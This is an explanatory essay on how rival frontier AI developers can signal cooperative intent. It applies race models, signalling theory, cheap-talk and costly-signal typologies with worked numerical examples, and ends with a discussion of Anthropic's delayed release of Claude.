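# Costly and cheap signals in cooperation among competing AI developers

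## What is at issue when rival AI developers cooperate?

Only a few companies, called frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors in AI models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and Chinese companies compete with this group. These rivals compete for customers, but they also sit on common bodies, sign joint commitments and exchange warnings. Observers often take such acts as evidence that the companies trust one another or that their race has become less bitter, but whether the acts support that conclusion depends on what else could have produced them.

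Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Developers also compete for staff and computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects computing power increasingly to decide who has the advantage, as TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports. Developers compete for the technical lead as well. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI now speeds up the building of the next generation of AI. If he is right, a lead may widen by itself, and coming second is a greater disadvantage than it used to be.

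Cooperation among these companies takes five main forms:

- They join common bodies. The main one is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for AI safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; xAI is not on the list.
- They sign commitments. On 29 September 2026 leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, recounts. OpenAI later cited this accord when it gave four outside evaluators access to its internal models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
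- They test one another's models. One developer gives a competitor's researchers access, and those researchers look for dangerous or deceptive behaviour.
- They share research, through papers with authors from several companies, common benchmarks or pooled data.
- They call for a slowdown. Amodei did so on 12 September 2026. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the direction.

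### Why a rival's attitude matters for safety

A simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why it matters how rival AI developers regard one another. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The larger μ is, the more capability matters relative to dropping precautions. When μ is small, a team can gain a great deal by dropping them.

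A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins as long as the result is safe, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors leave aside values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

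Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that all teams have settled on the same *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so taking the rival's place brings *se*, and the expected gain from trimming is ε*se*/μ. The expected loss is ε/*n*, the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at

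*s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ is at least as large as *en*, trimming does not pay and every team chooses complete safety. With μ set to 1, the formula gives these levels:

| Enmity *e* | Safety with two teams | Safety with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, so five teams at full enmity end in disaster four times out of five. Enmity does not reduce safety until it exceeds μ/*n*. Above that level, safety drops quickly at first and then more slowly, so a small reduction in enmity achieves little when enmity is high. With five teams, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.75 raises safety only from 0.20 to 0.27, while reducing it from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles safety.

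Real developers know something about one another's strength, at least from the products they release. When every team in the model knows every team's capability, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the level of enmity. A narrow lead and strong enmity therefore make the leader careless. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability.

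The model is simple. Each team moves once, all teams share the same *e*, and there is one finish line. It also does not specify where *e* comes from. A developer that holds no grudge still loses customers and investors when a rival wins, and that loss enters *e* along with any personal hostility, so enmity can be high even when chief executives are courteous to each other. In newer models, firms react to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find conditions under which two firms that care only about profit hold back because a disaster would ruin both.

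### Enmity, trust, reputation and shared interest

Armstrong and his co-authors suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technologies, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. That may well work, but their model gives no support for it, because enmity is a fixed number in the model and no variable represents trust. The suggestion also groups together measures that a developer's rivals need to distinguish.

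Enmity is the strength of a developer's preference for its own success over a rival's, all else equal. Trust is a developer's belief that a rival will keep cooperating even when it could gain by cheating. Enmity and trust are separate, so a developer can trust a rival whose success it resents, or distrust one it wishes well. Reputation is what outsiders such as customers, job applicants, legislators and investors believe about a developer, rightly or wrongly. A shared interest is an incentive that exists when the same outcome benefits both firms, whatever they feel about each other.

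Whether a developer has grounds to trust a rival is a separate issue from how much it would mind the rival winning. Asked about Anthropic's safety practices in November 2026, Altman said, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing," according to TheWrap. He found the grounds for trust thin on both sides, but his remark doesn't indicate how much he would mind if Anthropic won.

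A simple case shows that all four need not go together. Two developers strongly dislike each other. An outside company puts enormous numbers of questions to both firms' models and trains a low-cost imitation on the answers. One developer works out how the attacker does it. Its enmity is a reason to keep quiet and let the rival suffer. But an imitation of the rival's model will take customers from both firms, and the developer would like to hear about the next attack that the rival spots first. If these gains are larger than whatever it gets from the rival's loss, it sends the warning, even though its enmity hasn't changed. The trust involved need only cover the handling of one message. If the two firms announce the exchange, their reputations may still improve.

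Something close to this happened in 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three firms had begun to share information about Chinese competitors that copy their models in this way, a practice called adversarial distillation. They shared it through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members had signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). A think-tank brief, FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), took the news as a sign that China's conduct "has begun to turn foes into friends". The evidence does not show this, because three firms that were still foes could have made the same arrangement once the copying threatened all of them, and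 the brief itself describes them as competing intensely.

Such arrangements can also work with little trust. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research and policy agenda, recommends that developers define in advance which information is in and out of scope, partly to separate security work from product or commercial coordination. It calls mainly for confidence that other participants will treat sensitive disclosures predictably and apply the rules consistently. A firm can have this confidence in a competitor even if it would not trust that competitor to hold back a dangerous model.

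A lack of cooperation does not reliably indicate hostility either, since two developers on good terms might decline to cooperate because of legal limits or the work of arranging a deal. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and according to *AI Integrity* the existing exemptions for sharing security information do not necessarily cover AI-specific attacks such as training-data poisoning. Developers disagree about how much this matters. Amodei holds that some forms of coordination on pace would need government support for legal reasons. According to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said in September 2026 that his company saw no need for an antitrust exemption to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety. Direct deals also take work to arrange. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating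 the AGI Race*, assumes that they are rare because the partners must find assets that fit together, settle who owns the results and check compliance without an arbiter.

### What makes cooperation on safety easier

Trust and incentives meet in a single inequality in the work of Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. By cooperation they mean that a developer keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and the social effects of its systems. Firms that cooperate in this sense go on competing in research and products. Let *p* be the probability, in one developer's estimate, that the other will cooperate. The developer receives *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it cuts corners while the other cooperates, and *d* if both cut corners. Cooperation is then the rational choice if

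*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five factors favour cooperation. High trust means a high *p*. Shared upside means that mutual cooperation is worth a lot (*a*), and low exposure means that a firm loses little if it cooperates alone (*b*). Low advantage means that a firm gains little by exploiting a careful rival (*c*), and shared downside means that a race in which everyone cuts corners is bad for all (*d*). Enmity affects cooperation by changing these payoffs. Askell and colleagues treat it mainly as a matter of exposure, since it makes losing to the other firm worse.

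Some invented numbers show how the factors interact. With *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 1, a developer should cooperate if it thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is above one half. If customers start to reward careful firms and *b* rises to 0.5, a chance above one third is enough. If *c* rises to 5 instead, the developer should not cooperate however much it trusts its rival, because cutting corners has the higher payoff whatever the other firm does. An outside observer who sees a developer start to cooperate therefore cannot tell from that alone whether it has come to trust its rival or its payoffs have changed.

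Askell and her co-authors expect trust and incentives to reinforce each other. If one company demonstrably trusts another more, the other has reason to return that trust, and a loss of trust can spread the same way. Repeated dealings help because a firm that cheats today can expect retaliation later. They propose, among other things, joint research, which they found fairly limited in 2019, and more openness about how developers build and release their systems. The call for openness is in tension with the finding that knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. Developers can partly resolve this by disclosing more about their precautions than about their capabilities, though an inspector who sees the precautions will often learn something about the capabilities too. The analysis also assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which Askell and her co-authors concede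 may not be true. If it isn't, there is less of a race to restrain.

They add that companies should be willing to pay for credible demonstrations of their intention to cooperate. Such demonstrations are hard to make credible because looking cooperative is itself profitable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He offers this as proof that competition can raise standards, and perhaps it can, but the recruiting advantage also gives a developer with no goodwill towards its rivals a reason to adopt the practice. Calls for regulation can also be read as self-interested. Ya Libnan reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture",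 meaning rules that large companies can afford but start-ups cannot.

A developer that wanted only to beat its competitors could therefore still join the Forum, sign an accord at the White House and pass on a warning about a common attacker. An act is evidence of friendlier intentions only if a hostile developer would lose more by doing it than a friendly one would, which is the idea behind the theory of costly signals. The issue is which acts a hostile developer would not perform.

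## When does an act reveal what a developer intends?

A developer judging a rival has much the same problem as an employer hiring a stranger. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses hiring to model how an act can carry information. The applicant has a private type, here high or low productivity, which the employer cannot see. The applicant chooses an act that the employer can see, such as staying in education for longer. The employer forms a belief about the applicant's type from that act and sets a wage to match. Applicants know the wages on offer when they decide how long to study, and the employer keeps its belief only if the people it hires turn out as it expected.

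In Spence's model, a low-productivity worker is worth 1 to the employer and a high-productivity worker is worth 2. A unit of education costs a low-productivity applicant 1 and a high-productivity applicant ½, and it makes nobody more productive. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units and 1 to everyone else. Low-productivity applicants will not get *y* units if 2 − *y* is less than 1, and high-productivity applicants will if 2 − *y*/2 is more than 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 meets both conditions. The two types then separate, meaning that they choose different amounts of education, and the employer can tell them apart. Spence shows that education can never be informative if it costs both groups the same.

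### Separation and pooling among developers

The same reasoning applies when one developer (the receiver) decides whether to trust another (the sender), whose type is either cooperative or rivalrous. Let *B* be the value to the sender of being trusted. An act separates the types if it costs a cooperative developer less than *B* and a rivalrous one more than *B*.

Take a receiver that puts the chance that its rival is cooperative at 0.4, and let *B* be 10. Some invented costs give these results:

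| Cost to a cooperative developer | Cost to a rivalrous developer | Who performs the act | Receiver's belief after the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | Only the cooperative type | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | Both | 0.4 |
| 9 | 9 | Both | 0.4 |
| 11 | 11 | Neither | No act to judge |
| 4, less 5 in earnings | 12, less 5 in earnings | Both | 0.4 |

Suppose an act brings a developer a benefit worth 10, and costs a cooperative developer 4 and a rivalrous one 12. Only the cooperative developer gains by performing it, so the act reveals the sender's type. If the rivalrous developer's cost is 8 instead, the act still costs it more, but both types perform it, which economists call pooling, and the receiver learns nothing. The receiver also learns nothing if the act costs both types 9, even though that is more than twice what the cooperative developer paid in the first case. Similarly, a developer that puts a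 very large sum into a joint safety project shows that it has the money and expects some return. To infer more, a rival would need a reason to think the project costs an unfriendly company more than a friendly one.

The last row adds an act that earns its sender money, for instance by attracting customers or recruits. Earnings of 5 reduce the costs to −1 and 7, so the cooperative developer would act for the money alone and the rivalrous one acts too. In this example, any earnings above 2 lead both to act, so the act no longer distinguishes them. Spence notes the same limit for education: if it raises productivity too much relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily and it may stop working as a signal. If both costs grow in proportion to the size of the act, making it more than a quarter larger would restore the separation by deterring the rivalrous developer. Amodei's remark that responsible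 practices helped Anthropic to recruit therefore makes those practices weaker evidence of its intentions to a rival, though it is not a reason to object to the practices.

Pooling can last even though nobody learns from it. In one version of Spence's model, everyone acquires the same amount of education because the employer would take anyone without it for a poor worker. Something similar could happen with a safety pledge. In the second invented case based on Askell and colleagues' inequality, a developer cooperates if it thinks its rival's chance of cooperating is above one third. A belief of 0.4 is enough, so developers of both types may sign simply to avoid looking hostile. If the receiver instead needs a belief of at least one half, signing no longer earns its trust when everyone signs. Some rivalrous developers will then stop signing, which makes the pledge somewhat informative again.

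Two features of Spence's model fit AI companies less well. First, education in the model can vary by small amounts, whereas a company either joins a body or stays out. Spence points out that if applicants could get only one unit of education or three, one unit would not distinguish the groups and three would be too costly even for the productive group. Second, the model covers only senders who are numerous and rarely in the market, so they have no reason to build a reputation for honest signals. Frontier developers are few and deal with each other constantly, so a developer's record of accurate statements may help make its signals credible, as cost does for a job applicant's.

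### Acts that sort types imperfectly

Few real acts perfectly separate cooperative developers from rivalrous ones, because executives misjudge costs, lawyers object, and some rivalrous developers will make a costly gesture that others would refuse. In such cases, the receiver can apply Bayes' rule by multiplying its prior odds that the developer is cooperative by the share of cooperative developers that perform the act, divided by the share of rivalrous developers that do.

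If an observer thinks the probability that a developer is cooperative is 0.4, the odds are 0.4 to 0.6, or two thirds. If 90% of cooperative developers and 60% of rivalrous ones would perform an act, seeing it multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises them to 1 and the probability to 0.5. If 90% of cooperative developers but only 10% of rivalrous ones would perform it, seeing it multiplies the odds by 9, which raises them to 6 and the probability to about 0.86. The act is stronger evidence in the second case only because fewer rivalrous developers would perform it.

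Refusals also carry information. In the 90% and 60% case, a developer's refusal to perform the act lowers the belief from 0.4 to about 0.14, a larger change than the act itself produces. Refusing to do something that nearly all developers do can therefore reveal more than doing it. The effect depends on how many cooperative developers also refuse. If legal worries lead 30% of them to refuse instead of 10%, a refusal lowers the belief only to 0.33.

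Several weak acts can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Five independent acts with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise an observer's belief from 0.4 to about 0.84. If a rivalrous developer would perform all five to recruit engineers, the last four add almost nothing. The percentages behind these ratios are guesses, because there are too few frontier developers to calculate reliable frequencies and observers can't see a developer's type directly. They have to estimate the percentages from what each type would gain and lose by acting.

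### When words are enough

Costly signals waste resources. In Spence's example, if there are equal numbers of more and less productive workers, even the more productive ones end up worse off than if nobody could signal. So it matters whether developers can inform each other by talking, which uses almost no resources. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and doesn't commit the sender to anything.

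Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that AI companies' explicit commitments to behave ethically cannot on their own signal ethical intent, because such commitments are informative only if the companies that make them reliably keep them. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that even a free message can be informative if the speaker would suffer from the listener's mistake, since she then has a reason to be truthful. In their example, an easy job would bore an applicant of high ability and a hard job would overwhelm one of low ability, so each tells the employer her real ability. But if the hard job pays better and the employer can hardly monitor performance, both applicants may want it, in which case both claim high ability and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

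When interests overlap only partly, as they often do, talk conveys rough categories instead of exact values, as Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose a developer learns how dangerous a new training method is on a scale from 0 to 1, and its rival considers every value equally likely. The rival wants its precautions to match the danger. The developer wants them to exceed the danger by 0.1, because precautions slow the rival down. It would therefore inflate any exact figure, and the rival would discount it. But it can credibly report whether the danger is below or above 0.3. If it reports "low", the rival chooses precautions of 0.15, the middle of that range, and if it reports "high", the rival chooses 0.65. A developer that finds a danger of exactly 0.3 wants precautions of 0.4, which is halfway between the two. It prefers the rival's response to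 "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and the response to "high" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

If the developer wanted only 0.02 of extra precaution, it could credibly report five grades of danger, but at 0.25 or more its messages would carry no information. Sobel and Crawford prove more generally, under further assumptions, that communication is more informative when preferences are more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands. A warning about an attacker that threatens both firms can therefore be quite precise, but a rival should expect much vaguer information from a warning that would also delay it by six months.

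Developers also talk about what they plan to do. Farrell and Rabin put two questions to any announced plan. Does the speaker want the listener to believe it only when it is true? If so, they call the message self-signalling. And if the listener believes it, does the speaker then have a reason to carry it out? Such a message is self-committing. Two standard games, with their payoffs, show the difference:

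| Outcome for one player | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 7 | 9 |
| It cooperates alone | 5 | 0 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 8 | 8 |
| Neither cooperates | 6 | 7 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. The speaker gets more by breaking it whether or not the other player believes it, and wants the other to cooperate in either case. In the stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only together, the promise is self-committing because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag gets 9 by joining in and 8 by hunting rabbits. Talk helps because both players want the same outcome and each mainly fears that the other will not hunt stag.

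The game theorist Robert Aumann objected that even in this stag hunt the promise is not self-signalling, because a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits still prefers the other to chase the stag, which raises the rabbit hunter's catch from 7 to 8. The listener is also hard to convince, since he should hunt stag only if the chance that the other will do so exceeds seven eighths. Farrell and Rabin take the objection seriously but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. In a laboratory study, *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, players cooperated more when they received messages or knew the other player's last move than when they had no information. Which worked better depended on the game, broadly as Farrell and Rabin had argued.

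A developer that hears a rival say "we will hold back if you do" also does not know the rival's preferences. A cooperative rival has the preferences of the stag hunt and would hold back if the developer did, while a rivalrous one has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and would press ahead either way. Both want the developer to hold back, so both have a reason to send the message.

### Gestures that reassure

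States that arm out of mutual fear have the same difficulty. The political scientist Andrew Kydd proposed a solution in a 2000 article and in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Trustworthy parties can begin with a gesture that is large enough that an exploiter would not copy it, but small enough that they would survive if the other side took advantage. Once both sides have made the gesture, they move on to more important matters. Between developers, the gesture might be a short delay to a minor product, and the more important matter might be a pause in training the most capable model.

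Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the model with these payoffs. A trustworthy side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other, while an untrustworthy side gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits the other. Either type gets −1 if the other exploits it and 0 if neither cooperates. The sides play twice, and the first round's payoffs are multiplied by *α*, so *α* is the size of the first-round gesture relative to the second round. Let *t* be the probability each side initially assigns to the other being trustworthy.

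Cooperating in the first round costs an untrustworthy side exactly *α*, because it gets 1 instead of 2, or −1 instead of 0. A trustworthy side gains *α* by cooperating if the other side is trustworthy too, and loses *α* if it is not, so its expected cost is *α*(1 − 2*t*). In return, each can win the other's cooperation in the second round. This is worth 2 if the other side is trustworthy and nothing otherwise, or 2*t* on average. The gesture separates the types if

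*α*(1 − 2*t*) < 2*t* < *α*.

This is the condition from the developers' example, with 2*t* in place of *B*. The costs differ because only the untrustworthy type gives up something it wanted by not exploiting the other side. Both types lose equally when the other side exploits them.

| Initial belief *t* | Smallest gesture that separates | Largest gesture that separates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
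| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |

An exploiter would sometimes copy a gesture below the lower limit and cheat later, when more is at stake. Even a trustworthy side would not risk a gesture above the upper limit. Kydd concludes that a suitable gesture always exists, however little the parties trust each other. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst of one another, reply that in practice gestures are nearly always either too low-risk to be informative or too dangerous to make. The numbers partly support both views. There is a usable range at every level of trust, but at a belief of 0.1 it is so narrow that a small misjudgement would miss it.

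Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 participants, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. Each pair knew the chance that a player was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest, and pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round after middling stakes. But these pairs cooperated much less often than the model predicts. Their best second-round rate was just over 40% across all levels of trust, and 54% at the highest level of trust.

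Part of the reason was undue pessimism. Even when cooperation was the better bet, trustworthy players refused it in the first round 43% of the time. Those who refused also learned less from the other player's cooperation, correctly guessing that player's type in 65% of cases, compared with 79% for those who had cooperated. Chief executives with lawyers and analysts may do better than students, though they also have more to lose. Even a well-chosen gesture could fail because the rival does not believe it.

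Kydd's model also does not specify why a party is trustworthy. A trustworthy party is one that prefers joint cooperation to exploiting the other, and a developer may have that preference out of goodwill or because a safety scandal would hurt the whole industry. In either case, a successful gesture gives a rival reason to trust the developer, but it does not show that hostility has decreased.

### Misread acts and indices

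An observer can also draw the wrong conclusion from a costly act. Jervis (1983) recounts how Theodore Roosevelt's actions made another country less willing to cooperate against Japan, contrary to Roosevelt's expectations. In a survey experiment that Kim reports in *Quick on the Draw*, Americans showed a negativity bias, giving bad news more weight than good when they interpreted other states' costly signals. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, found that for three of the four kinds of cost, a low cost made a signal no more credible than no cost at all. A developer may therefore get no credit for a small but well-aimed sacrifice, while observers may give too much credit to a large sacrifice that any competitor would have made.

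One way round this is to look at conduct that the sender did not choose for its effect on observers. Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), separated signals from indices. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile of him, describes his signals as cheap indications of what an actor intends and his indices as too costly or too integral to the actor to fake easily. Spence borrowed the terms but defined them differently. For him, a signal is any visible trait that the applicant can change, even at great expense, and an index is one that the applicant cannot change, such as age. He adds that a changeable trait can become an index in practice. People could buy a house to look creditworthy, but the cost so far exceeds the gain that they don't, so a lender can treat home ownership as an index.

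The way a developer divides its computing power between safety work and new products might serve as an index in this sense, since few companies would change it just to impress a competitor, but rivals can seldom see that division. Rosenstock also warns that a sign can become less reliable once companies know that others reward it, so an index may turn into an ordinary signal after observers start publishing rankings based on it. Other indices are easy to see but reveal a different trait. Heavy spending on data centres is good evidence that a developer means to stay in the race, but not that it is hostile to its rivals, since a company with no ill will towards them would spend the money too.

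## What kinds of cost can make a signal credible?

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a state leader can make a threat credible to a rival. She can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops, or tie her hands by creating audience costs, which voters impose if she does not follow through. An AI developer sinks costs when it builds a data centre, because the money is spent whatever it does afterwards. It ties its hands when it publicly promises to delay a model, since it is penalised only if it breaks the promise.

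In the equilibrium of Fearon's game model, no leader bluffs by sending either kind of signal and then giving way when a rival challenges her. Leaders also do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A leader holds a territory that a neighbour wants. Half of leaders are resolved and value the territory at 20, and the rest are unresolved and value it at 8. A war lowers a leader's payoff by 5 and gives her an even chance of keeping the territory, so it is worth 5 to a resolved leader and −1 to an unresolved one. Giving way is worth 0. Three in four neighbours leave a leader alone if they expect her to fight, and the rest challenge her regardless.

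The first kind is a sunk cost. An unresolved leader who copied the signal would keep the territory three times in four, which is worth 6 to her, so a sunk cost of 6 removes her reason to bluff. The resolved leader still gains by incurring it, because otherwise every neighbour would take her for unresolved and challenge her.

Suppose instead that a leader can promise to fight and accept a penalty of 2 if she gives way. The unresolved leader would then rather fight and lose 1 than give way and lose 2. Her promise is no longer a bluff, and most neighbours leave her alone too. A penalty of only 0.5 would not help her. A leader who meant to fight would lose nothing more by accepting the larger penalty, so a neighbour would take the smaller one as a sign of weak resolve.

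| | Sunk cost of 6 | Penalty of 2 for giving way |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved leader's expected payoff | 10.25 | 16.25 |
| Unresolved leader's expected payoff | 0 | 5.75 |
| Chance of war | 12.5% | 25% |

Tying hands leaves a leader better off because she incurs no penalty if she keeps her word. But it also doubles the risk of war, because it commits leaders who would otherwise have given way, and one neighbour in four challenges them anyway. A developer that commits itself to a pause runs a similar risk, since it is stuck with the pause if a rival presses ahead. Fearon was puzzled that the reasoning ruling out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real crisis.

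Real acts rarely fall on only one side of the distinction. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that mobilisation costs money whatever happens but also raises the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive relative to giving way. A pure sunk cost can inform an opponent but can't commit the sender, because the money is already spent when she decides whether to fight. In his model, challengers who care little about the territory do not mobilise, those who care moderately mobilise and attack, and those who care most mobilise so heavily that the defender gives in without a war.

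Similarly, a developer that builds a laboratory for testing dangerous capabilities spends money it can't recover and makes its later tests cheaper, so a promise to test becomes easier to keep. But if the equipment also helps to train stronger models, it makes racing more attractive. A rival therefore needs to consider how the spending changes the developer's incentives, as well as how much was spent.

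### Four kinds of cost

Quek observed that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ in two respects at once: when the sender pays, and whether the amount depends on its later conduct. Combining the two properties gives four kinds:

| | Same cost whatever the sender does later | Cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| Sender pays now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| Sender pays later | Instalment cost | Tied hands |

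Quek illustrates instalment costs with an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost and running it is an instalment cost. He estimates that a base with 20 warheads costs about $260 million a year to run, compared with $384 million in total for the special facilities at existing airbases. Some instalments are unavoidable, for example because closing the base would cost more than keeping it. The sender can stop paying other instalments, so it needs some further penalty to make its promise to pay credible. A developer that announces five years of funding for outside inspectors therefore sends a weaker signal than one that signs a five-year contract it cannot cancel.

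Civil defence offers the clearest examples of reducible costs. A government that builds bomb shelters spends money now and recovers part of it if it carries out its threat, because the shelters reduce the damage from war. When President Kennedy announced the naval blockade of Cuba in 1962, he evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Quek counts the evacuation as a reducible cost because it would have done little to help fight a war but would have made one less painful.

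If a developer backs a promise of restraint with a sunk cost of 5, or owes the 5 in instalments, it loses 5 whether or not it keeps its word. If it ties its hands, it pays 5 only if it breaks its word. A reducible cost, such as a deposit of 5 that is returned only if the developer keeps its word, has the same effect on its incentives. Tied hands and reducible costs can therefore change what a developer will do, whereas sunk and instalment costs can only reveal what it already wanted to do. With a deposit, nobody needs to collect money from a developer that has just broken its promise, but the developer has to find the money in advance.

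### How people judge the four kinds

In December 2017 Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All of them read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each read about one kind of cost only, at a level of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly, with both the kind and the level set at random. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average ratings:

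| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High costs made a threat more credible than no cost did for every kind of cost except instalment costs, where the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.147). Low costs helped only when they were reducible. For the other three kinds, credibility ratings fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Quek suggests that people take a small sacrifice as a sign that the sender would not make a larger one, as Fearon had conjectured. A sender who pays a reducible cost gets the money back by carrying out the threat, which is a reason to believe the threat even when the sum is small.

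Comparisons between the kinds of cost need more caution. At a cost of 0, all four descriptions mean the same thing, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is wider than the effect of a high cost in three of the four experiments, so the wording alone must have influenced people a good deal. A low reducible cost also scored below a costless threat in the tied-hands wording. The finding about small reducible costs is a reason to examine deposits more closely, but it comes from a single experiment about threats between imaginary countries. A chief executive judging a competitor's promise of restraint may react differently.

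### The delay of Claude

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They class public commitments to test AI models as tying hands and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. Instalment costs include tools that track the AI chips in data centres, and reducible costs include investment in models that are easier to interpret.

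The brief lists licensing requirements among the sunk costs, but they fit poorly there because a rule that binds every developer cannot distinguish one from another. Such a rule may still reveal something about the government that adopts it. The brief also defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down. That describes tied hands and reducible costs, but with the other two kinds the sender bears the cost whether or not it backs down.

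In their brief, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner discuss Anthropic's decision not to release an early version of its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic changed course only after OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. They interpret the delay as an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up possible future revenue to avoid setting off hasty releases elsewhere. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious interest in praising its competitor.

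Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic held back an early version of Claude in 2022 out of worry that a release "would kick off an arms race". According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he thinks the delay probably gained the world a few months. He also said the decision had a clear business cost. Anthropic lost the market lead and launched Claude in March 2023, according to NDTV.

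The label "instalment cost" fits only part of the cost of Anthropic's delay. Anthropic could have ended the delay in any week, so it was not bound to lose future revenue. The lasting disadvantage of arriving second does fit, since Anthropic could not undo it later. But the size of that disadvantage became clear only after ChatGPT succeeded. What a rival can infer depends on what Anthropic expected to lose when it decided to wait, and in 2022 nobody had shown that such a chatbot could attract a mass market.

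A developer may also have commercial reasons to wait. A young company might want to improve its product first, let another firm risk an embarrassing launch, or profit from a reputation for caution. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes Amodei's argument that the way Anthropic competes can start a "race to the top" on safety. Anthropic released Claude after another company had launched first, as either a developer afraid of starting a race or one content to follow would do.

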